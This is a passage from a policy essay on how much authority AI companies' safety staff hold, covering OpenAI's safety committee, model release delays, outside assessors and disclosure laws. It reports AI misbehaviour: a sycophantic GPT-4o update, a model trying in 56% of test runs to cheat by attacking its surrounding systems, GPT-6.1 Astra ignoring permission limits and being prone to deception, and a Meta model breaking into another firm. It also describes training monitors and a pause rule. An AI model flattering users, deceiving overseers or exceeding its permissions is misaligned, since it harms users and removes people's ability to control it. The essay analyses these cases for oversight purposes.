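The committee depends on company leaders to brief it, and a minor update may never reach it. When the undertakings took effect, its three members other than Kolter also sat on the for-profit board, so they had to switch roles to overrule a company they helped run. Nathan Calvin, the AI policy lawyer, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. But he said the commitments could turn out to be "just words on paper", which would in effect be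 the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI did not answer questions from the news site CalMatters about how it would keep the nonprofit independent.

It is unclear whether the committee has ever used its power. Kolter told O'Brien that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but he declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. OpenAI said the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model in 2024, but did not report any resulting change. The three posts in which OpenAI explained its restrictions on GPT-6 Astra in 2026 don't mention the committee.

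Confidentiality has a legitimate purpose, since directors may speak more freely in private and a detailed account could reveal how to misuse a model. But OpenAI could publish a yearly count of the releases the committee delayed without revealing those details. The California agreement requires notice when the committee's powers change, but doesn't specifically require notice when the committee uses them. OpenAI's directors and senior staff must be available to meet regularly with the attorney general's office, so officials may know more than the public.

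Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models before leaving in 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He asked the public to judge OpenAI and its competitors "by externally verifiable behavior and results", which is difficult when the committee's decisions are secret.

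### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, agreeing with their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and published an unusually detailed account of the mistake in May.

OpenAI had trained the model with several reward signals, which score its answers so that training can favour the high-scoring ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like to hear that they are right, so this signal could reward agreement as well as usefulness. OpenAI concluded that the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Other changes, including better use of a user's earlier conversations, may have added to the effect,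 though each had looked beneficial by itself.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and the results looked good. So did the results of an A/B test, which compared the behaviour of a small share of users who received the new version with that of everyone else. Expert testers also talked to the model at length, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it.

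OpenAI had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague warning about the update. It launched the update because users in the trial had seemed to like it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The favourable A/B test result was poor evidence against the testers' concern, because an A/B test can show that people enjoy a model's answers, and people enjoy flattery. Still, the decision to release the update was easier to defend at the time than it is in hindsight. Testers probably have doubts about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and a company that stopped for all of them would release very little.

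The testers apparently had an advisory role. Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. This gave the testers' opinions more weight, but OpenAI did not say that testers could block a launch over managers' objections.

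David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 major OpenAI launches before he resigned, wrote that releasing systems and fixing them afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. OpenAI was able to reverse one such failure, the GPT-4o update, in about a day, but it couldn't take back a model's weights after releasing them or undo an attack that a model had carried out on another company.

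### GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The framework requires safeguards at that level during development as well as before release.

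OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company also told the White House it planned to delay the release.

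After the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI had separately paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It disclosed this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

The same post describes a limited power for staff to stop work. Automated monitors watch the most capable models during training and tests that involve tools. If they detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

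This rule is stronger than a right to advise because it sets a deadline and makes stopping the default, so nobody has to persuade an executive to stop the work while a model may be attacking something. However, it applies to work in progress and gives the teams no say over whether OpenAI later releases the model. The monitoring also takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

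By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded from further tests that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September but limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

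The safeguards appear to have improved the model. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and good behaviour in a simulation does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, but the tests measure what the company said it used the extra weeks to improve.

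The exact length of the delay is unclear. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of the development and release over "several weeks", but it had not published an earlier launch date. The 27 days between the first announcement and the start of the release include time OpenAI would have needed anyway.

As far as the posts show, the company's executives were following a framework that OpenAI had adopted in 2023, when no model was near the Critical level. One of the main advantages of a written threshold is that it can be set in advance. Once the evaluators reported their results, anyone who wanted to carry on as before would have had to argue against the company's published rules. The evaluators had influence and could cite those rules, but they had no veto, because the leaders could still reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice about which safeguards were sufficient.

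OpenAI also had reasons to publicise the delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares, and that Anthropic had just insisted its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue. A company that warns its model may be dangerously capable also advertises the model's abilities to customers. But the restrictions had drawbacks for OpenAI too. It acknowledged that they would block some legitimate work by companies trying to find flaws in their own systems, and those companies were potential customers.

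### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release, and OpenAI confirmed it.

Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, said that Astra 6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar". Training had made the model more persistent, which helps with tasks that take hours but may also lead it to ignore limits on what it is allowed to do. Jackson (2026) adds in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it was more prone to deception than earlier models. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model to date". A safety result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even when their names are nearly the same.

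Of the decisions described here, this one comes closest to safety staff stopping a release. The concerns came from OpenAI's researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The company cancelled a launch planned for the following month, and its head of safety explained why. But it is unclear from these accounts who made the final decision. Jain reported to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, and the framework let OpenAI's leaders reject the advice of safety staff. The leaders may have agreed with Jain immediately, or she may have had the power to hold the model back without them, and the announcement would have been the same in either case.

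OpenAI made the decision under pressure. It had recently stopped training its latest models after more incidents with its agents, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A deceptive model that caused another break-in would have been very damaging, so a company that cared only about its business might well have made the same decision.

The decision also left OpenAI with other models to sell. On 29 September it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an update to a different model at a fifth of Astra's price, as The Standard reported. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). That was between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned launch of GPT-6.1, depending on the intended day in October. In a document published the day after the release, the company described the GPT-6.1 decision as a postponement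 to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, whereas the September headlines had used the word "cancelled".

Shelving a release doesn't remove every risk, because the company still has the model. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in an internal test. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally (*Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*). A safety team whose authority begins at the public launch would have acted too late to prevent the accidents of 2026.

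Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not decide alone whether to release a potentially dangerous product. The same company could decide differently next time, and the public would have no right to object.

### Other delays in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2, a week before its planned launch, so that staff could run more safety tests. It was the second postponement that summer, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). OpenAI publicly released the weights on 5 August, about three weeks after the planned July launch.

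Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 because of its hacking skills, giving it to selected organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in their software. The chief executive and the scaling officer share such decisions under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but the company did not report any disagreement between them. In September Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. According to KTVU, one possible reason for caution was that a Muse model had broken into another company's systems during a test that an outside firm had set up incorrectly.

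### The decisions compared

The table sets these cases side by side. "Advisory" includes cases where staff had no publicly known power to block the release.

| Model | Who raised the concern | Who decided | Formal power | What changed, and for how long | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 (history) | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI | None known | Staged release over nine months | OpenAI |
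| First Claude, 2022 (history) | Anthropic's leaders | Anthropic's leaders | Ordinary control of the company | Research use only for most of a year | Anthropic |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 (history) | OpenAI's staff and outside testers | OpenAI | Joint board reviewed major releases | More than six months of testing and changes | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 (history) | A former OpenAI researcher, afterwards | Microsoft | Joint board's approval, which Microsoft did not get | No delay | The former researcher, then Microsoft |
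| GPT-4o, 2024 (history) | Safety testers | OpenAI's leaders | Advisory | About a week of testing, no delay | Anonymous staff |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers | OpenAI, no person named | Advisory | No delay; withdrawal began after three days | OpenAI |
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | Not disclosed | Altman announced it | Committee could halt it | About three weeks for more tests | Altman |
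| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Scaling officer and chief executive approve | Selected organisations only | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | OpenAI's evaluators | OpenAI, no person named | Framework required safeguards; committee could halt it | Several weeks; limited hacking features | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI, no person named | Leaders could reject staff advice; committee could halt it | No October release; successor in November | Wall Street Journal, then OpenAI |
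| A Muse model, 2026 | Not disclosed | Meta | Not disclosed | Delay of unknown length | Zuckerberg |

No row shows staff holding back a release that executives wanted to launch. This may still have happened, since a company would have little reason to announce that its staff had overruled its executives. But a list of delays is not enough to show that a safety team has the power to stop a release. Showing that would require a written rule that gives the team this power and a case in which the team used it against the executives' wishes.

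Astra's evaluators and the GPT-4o testers could only advise, but overruling Astra's evaluators would have been much more awkward. They had test results and a threshold that their employer had published years earlier, while the GPT-4o testers had a feeling that something was wrong and no agreed measure of it.

### Which decisions become public

In eight of the 11 cases the company delayed or limited a release, and in seven of those the company or its chief executive told the public. In the other three the release went ahead as planned. Former or anonymous employees disclosed two of them, and OpenAI explained the third after users had noticed the problem.

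One would expect that pattern if each side publishes the decisions that support its case. A delay makes a company look careful, so the company announces it. Staff who lost an argument may describe it to a journalist, usually after they have left. Changes that an engineer makes after a quiet conversation with a safety reviewer may be the most common result of safety work, but nobody has much reason to publicise them. Companies that do mention such changes may not say what they were, as with Microsoft's reply about the Bing Image Creator warning.

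The public record can mislead outsiders about how often safety staff get their way. Suppose that they object to 100 launches. Executives delay 20 of the launches, have the problem fixed in 30 others without a delay, and overrule the staff on the remaining 50. The company announces 15 of the delays, and former staff disclose five of the overruled objections. Outsiders know of only those 20 cases, so the staff seem to have won three-quarters of their disputes, when they actually won half. If the company had handled all 100 objections the same way but announced only five delays, and former staff had disclosed 15 overruled objections, the staff would seem to have lost three-quarters.

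A complete internal record of objections and their outcomes would solve most of this problem if someone independent could read it. The four outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November 2026 might eventually do so. But Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, said that if an employee not on an approved list contacted its assessors, they would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

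OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the arrangement. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. But assessors would have to know whom to ask for, and they are unlikely to know about a tester who objected only in a private chat.

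## How companies describe their safety staff to governments and the public

AI companies have described their safety work in promises to the White House, policies for a British summit, a reply to US senators, yearly reports and survey answers. People who want to know how much authority a safety team has usually start with what its company has published. They would find it especially useful to know how many people work on safety, what money or computing power they control, whom they report to, who can stop a release, and who has left.

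### Promises to governments, 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to a list of voluntary commitments that the White House published. They promised to test their models before release, protect the weights and report the models' limitations. In the one sentence directly about staff, the companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The list did not specify what such a team could do, or how anyone could tell that a company had empowered one. When Meta broke up its Responsible AI team four months later, it was therefore unclear whether the company had broken its commitment.

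The British government asked for more detail before its AI Safety Summit that November. It published a list of nine kinds of safety practice, including testing, security and plans for handling more dangerous models, and leading developers responded with their own policies. Staffing was not one of the nine, so a company could address every heading without revealing how many people did the work. OpenAI announced its Preparedness team and named its leader six days before the summit, but outsiders usually learn a team's name and leader anyway.

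In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its 20% computing pledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Sam Altman publicly reaffirmed the pledge. In a letter signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, OpenAI told the senators that the pledge had always applied to safety work across the company, not to one team.

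Kwon's explanation matched the broad reading that the pledge's original wording allowed. Suppose OpenAI uses 2% of the relevant computing power on aligning superintelligent systems, 6% on filters and tests for ChatGPT, and 12% on training models to follow instructions safely. It could then report that 20% went to safety, although most of that would be work any chatbot company needs. Neither Altman nor Kwon told the senators how much computing power safety staff had used so far.

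Altman was more specific about former staff, saying that in May OpenAI had removed contract terms that required employees to stay silent and terms that let the company cancel share options already granted. Outsiders can check this more easily than claims about the use of chips, because former employees have copies of their contracts.

### What companies choose to publish

Companies report different facts about their safety staff. Microsoft and Google have published headcounts of their responsible AI staff, though each company decided whom to count. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describe who approves a release, but give much less detail on what happens if safety staff and executives disagree. The best-known figure for computing power is still the amount OpenAI pledged to safety work, which does not show how much was used.

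Departures are the hardest of the five facts to find in company reports. Companies announce appointments, but the public usually hears about resignations and dismissals from journalists or the people who left. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* describes five such cases from autumn 2026. One involved Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic and accused both companies of playing with people's lives. A company could publish a yearly count of departures without naming anyone. If it gave the same figure for its other researchers, readers could tell whether safety staff were leaving unusually fast.

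Companies often describe this work in terms of values. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that "independent, trusted third party assessments play a critical role" in AI safety, and that it hoped to "foster trust in the depth of our capability evaluations and safeguards". The second passage is unusually open about how outside testing can benefit the company's reputation. Readers need other information to judge whether the testing is deep, though the passage doesn't imply that it is shallow.

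Companies tend to give more information when asked a precise question. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies in a safety index and sends them a voluntary survey. One question was whether outside organisations had tested a particular model before its release, and which ones. In its answer, published in the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said they had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. Anyone can ask those five organisations to confirm this. But a list of testers does not show whether a bad result could have stopped the launch.

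In theory, companies might reveal their safety staffing without a law, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose that three companies have 100, 60 and 20 safety staff, and that each can prove its number at no expense. The company with 100 publishes first. Regulators then assume that each of the other two has about 40, the average of 60 and 20, so the company with 60 publishes too. Regulators can then infer that the last company has 20, even if it publishes nothing.

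Publishing safety staff numbers works only if the numbers are comparable and someone can verify them. If one company counts full-time researchers and another counts every engineer with some responsibility for its AI principles, a company that publishes no figures can dismiss the others' as meaningless. A law could solve this by requiring every company to use the same definition.

### California's SB 53

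California was the first American state to pass a law specifically on the safety of the most advanced AI models. *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it;
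- explain in the framework how they review risk assessments before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- describe the internal governance practices that make sure staff carry out the framework;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and reveals how far outside evaluators took part;
- regularly send a state office summaries of the risks from using their models internally;
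- give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter.

The law firm ZwillGen points out that a system card can serve as the report on a new model. Companies may also remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Most of these clauses are about procedures. The governance clause comes closest to addressing authority, but it lets the company describe its own arrangements. A framework can satisfy it without giving the number of safety staff, their budget or the name of the person in charge. The law also does not require companies to report staff departures.

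The whistleblowing clauses protect employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. This gives safety staff some of the protection from dismissal that most of the teams in earlier disputes lacked. But the clauses do not cover reports to outside evaluators, so they probably would not have protected Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR, which he says are why he lost his job at OpenAI.

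Another clause makes voluntary statements more believable. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. If a company writes that its head of safety can block a launch, and executives then launch over her refusal, California's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation. Detailed statements are therefore riskier for companies that don't follow them, and this difference in risk makes the statements informative signals in Spence's sense. But the clause also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, and $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company these duties cover.

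Assessments of the law differ mainly over how useful disclosure is. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law with ten principles, including accountability and governance, and finds that it meets them only partially or vaguely. This result depends partly on the choice of principles, which go further than California's legislators intended to go. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents the law more favourably, as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. That strategy is reasonable for subjects that companies have to report on, but it may produce little evidence about the authority of safety staff, because companies decide how much to disclose about it.

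### New York and the European code

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to California's law, which emphasizes published frameworks and governance practices. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours under the New York law, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish yearly reports. That office could collect comparable facts about safety staff, though the law mainly concerns procedures.

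The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals much more with people. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed, but Meta refused.

The code's chapter on safety and security requires a company to divide responsibility for large-scale risks among four roles. A board or similar body oversees how the company manages the risks. Executives and managers are responsible for the risks their own activities create. At least one senior executive supports and monitors risk management, and someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks whether it is adequate. The monitoring executive cannot also run research or product development. A vice-president for both research and safety, such as Mia Glaese at OpenAI, could not fill that role, though the company may have given it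 to another executive.

The company's leaders must also make sure that people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is almost the same as the first of the six questions about authority. The code sets no minimum, so "enough" might mean five people at one company and 50 at another, and a regulator who disagreed would have to argue each case. Signatories also promise to give staff who assess risks sufficient independence, to let them challenge decisions, and not to retaliate against those who raise concerns with the authorities.

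If companies keep these promises, the code will do more for safety staff than either American law. But companies send most of the documents to the EU's AI Office, and need to publish summaries only where doing so would help manage the risks. European officials may therefore learn how a company has divided responsibility without its customers or job applicants finding out.

### What regulators learned about social media companies

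Social media companies already have to give more precise figures. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must report twice a year how many people they employ on content moderation, broken down by official European language. They must also describe the moderators' qualifications, training and support.

In autumn 2023, X, formerly Twitter, reported that it had 2,294 moderators working in English, 81 in German, 52 in French, two in Italian, and one each in Dutch and Polish. The total alone would not have shown that only one person covered Polish. In May 2024 the European Commission demanded more information from X because its next report showed almost 20% fewer moderators, covering seven European languages instead of 11. The Commission could see these cuts because X had to publish updated figures six months after the first report.

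The Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations. The head of this function reports directly to the management body, and the company cannot remove the head without that body's approval. AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to give their safety staff similar access to top management and protection from dismissal.

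Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the country's regulator for online safety, went further by asking about job cuts. In October 2023 she fined X A$610,500 for failing to answer questions about child sexual abuse material properly. The unanswered questions included how many safety and policy staff remained after Elon Musk's purchase of the company. X did provide figures in response to a separate legal notice about online hate, and the commissioner published them in January 2024:

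| Staff at X | Before the purchase, October 2022 | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust-and-safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators X employed directly | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contracted moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

The cut among engineers was much larger than the 30% fall in the total, because contracted moderators made up almost two-thirds of the original staff and X cut relatively few of them. Yet moderators depend on tools that engineers build. An AI company could likewise keep its total stable by hiring people to review chatbot conversations while losing most of the researchers who study dangerous models.

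X also told the commissioner that none of its full-time staff worked only on hateful conduct, and that a broader group covered it along with other subjects. OpenAI described its preparedness work in similar terms in 2026. Such an arrangement can work well, but the commissioner learned of X's only by asking directly.

None of these figures measures authority. Facebook's Civic Integrity team had roughly 300 people when the company dispersed it, but the company's policy staff had always been able to overrule it. X's figures were also self-reported. Still, they came with dates, definitions and legal penalties, which makes them more useful than the figures AI companies volunteer.

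### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

Outside evaluators can also check a company's account. On 12 September 2026 Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to host independent evaluators, and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names the four organisations that will begin the work. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce study the behaviour and risks of AI models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

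| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the employees it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The agreed assessment covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
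| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors will see much more than an ordinary outside tester does. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive source code, training data, technical documents, monitoring records, and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). What each organisation gets depends on its assessment.

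Earlier access matters because of the Hugging Face attack in the summer. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo added that many risks depend on a company's procedures and norms as much as on the model. A tester who only sends questions to a chatbot cannot find out whether the company's monitors cover every internal use, or how staff respond to an alarm.

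Time matters too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack first got two days at OpenAI. Two more invitations brought the total to six. They had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than a human researcher's. Apollo's six people will have four months, which should let them read more of the evidence themselves. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI denies the allegations.)

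### What the assessors may ask and publish

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses them. OpenAI may also withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect its intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable. The promise is valuable but hard to enforce, since Apollo would have to judge why OpenAI withheld a document that Apollo had not read.

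Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer says that a manager overruled a warning from the safety team and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo needs a document or another record. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where the warning might be. The rule is reasonable, because an employee may be mistaken or have a grievance, but it makes disputes between safety staff and executives among the hardest things for Apollo to report.

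Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain its limits in public, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and how it affected the conclusions. OpenAI may remove evidence from the report because it is confidential, but not because a finding is embarrassing. Repeated refusals on the same subject would be informative even if readers never saw the evidence, though a single refusal would prove little.

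Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms an assessor works under. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. They will study a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited chains of thought. They can ask for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides equipment, workspace and computing power.

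Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives or directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted report. This partly makes up for the limits on publication, because the committee can stop a release. An outside assessor may have a clearer route to OpenAI's board than the company's own safety researchers have had. The public cannot read the redacted parts and will have to trust the committee to act on them.

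Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Its main audience is inside OpenAI, and thezvi thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal shows some independence, but Goodfire is still mainly helping OpenAI improve its models rather than checking OpenAI's claims for outsiders.

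### How the access compares with Altman's pledge

The arrangements fall short of "employee-like access". Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's, which is strong evidence because Transluce negotiated the terms and has to work with OpenAI under them. Unlike OpenAI's researchers, the assessors need approval to talk to staff and cannot read their messages. The engagements with announced lengths last between six weeks and four months.

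The four organisations are also doing less than some of them had proposed. Seven weeks before it accepted the narrower pilot, Apollo had argued for access equivalent to an employee's. METR had proposed a broad survey of the ways a company's models might misbehave, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed assessment was "less expansive". OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet agreed on its scope.

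GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that September, recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and coverage of the monitoring, permissions and alignment of AI agents that companies use internally. OpenAI's pilots cover alignment and some monitoring, but they are not continuous.

Signs of a narrower plan appeared before November. Ten days after Altman's pledge, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer. Boise State Public Radio reported that Korbak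 called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". Both men had a dispute with the company, but Transluce's terms support their main point about access.

OpenAI disputed that the access was shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said the assessors would get "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". The company again cited the lack of agreed standards. It also has a reasonable concern about secrecy, because METR works inside Anthropic too, and few companies would let someone read all their messages and then visit a competitor. But Altman presumably knew this when he made the promise, and OpenAI could have said in November that it had decided to offer less. In its announcement, it instead linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it had accepted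 independent assessments. According to thezvi, the announcement did not mention the September pledge.

Even if these pilots succeeded completely, most claims about safety staff would remain unchecked. The assessors are studying models, tests and monitors. Their published assignments do not include counting OpenAI's safety researchers, tracing how much of its 20% computing pledge it has delivered or finding out why people left. As thezvi observed, none of the four is checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The closest to such a check is a follow-up assessment of about eight weeks that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027, with information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

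## Why some teams lasted and others did not

AI companies publish few comparable facts about their safety staff, so outsiders have to piece together the history of these teams from announcements, leaks and press reports. This record has gaps, but it is enough to test some popular explanations of why companies kept some teams and closed others.

### The teams from 2020 to 2026

The table lists the best-documented ethics and catastrophic-risk teams, along with two OpenAI teams that did broader work on AGI.

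| Team | Subject | Founded | Reported size | Place or task | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI | Ethics | 2017 | About a dozen | Research division | Both leaders out by February 2021; joined a larger group |
| Google, Responsible Innovation | Ethics | 2018 | Unknown | Central team that helped apply the AI Principles | Split up, January 2024 |
| Google, central responsible-AI group | Ethics | 2021 | 200 (a target) | Research division | Moved to Google DeepMind, April 2024 |
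| Meta, Responsible AI | Ethics | 2018 | Five at first, later size unknown | Built fairness tools for product teams | Broken up, November 2023 |
| Meta, product ethics group | Ethics | Unknown | About two dozen | Looked for ethical problems in products | Closed, 2022 |
| Twitter, META | Ethics | By 2021 | Unknown | Studied Twitter's own algorithms | Nearly all laid off, November 2022 |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Ethics | Unknown | About 30 in 2020 | Worked with product designers | Closed, March 2023 |
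| Microsoft, Office of Responsible AI | Ethics | 2019 | Unknown | Central office that writes the company's rules | Still operating |
| Google DeepMind, safety researchers | Catastrophic risk | Before 2020 | Unknown | Research inside the main AI laboratory | Still publishing in 2025; later changes unknown |
| Anthropic, alignment and safeguards staff | Catastrophic risk | 2021 | Unknown | Several teams | Still operating; gained staff in November 2026 |
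| OpenAI, Superalignment | Catastrophic risk | July 2023 | About 25 at the end | Research | Dissolved, May 2024 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Catastrophic risk | Late 2023 | Unknown | Assessed models for catastrophic risks | Disputed since August 2026 |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | AGI in general | Unknown | Unknown | Advised the company | Closed, October 2024 |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | AGI in general | September 2024 | Seven at the end | Promoted the company's mission | Disbanded by February 2026 |

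The table probably contains too many failures, because a closure makes news and a team that carries on quietly does not.

### Did companies cut ethics and keep catastrophic-risk work?

A common account of these years is that companies cut their ethics teams while building up their catastrophic-risk teams. It fits well with 2022 and 2023, when companies closed or broke up four of the eight ethics teams in the table and OpenAI founded two catastrophic-risk teams.

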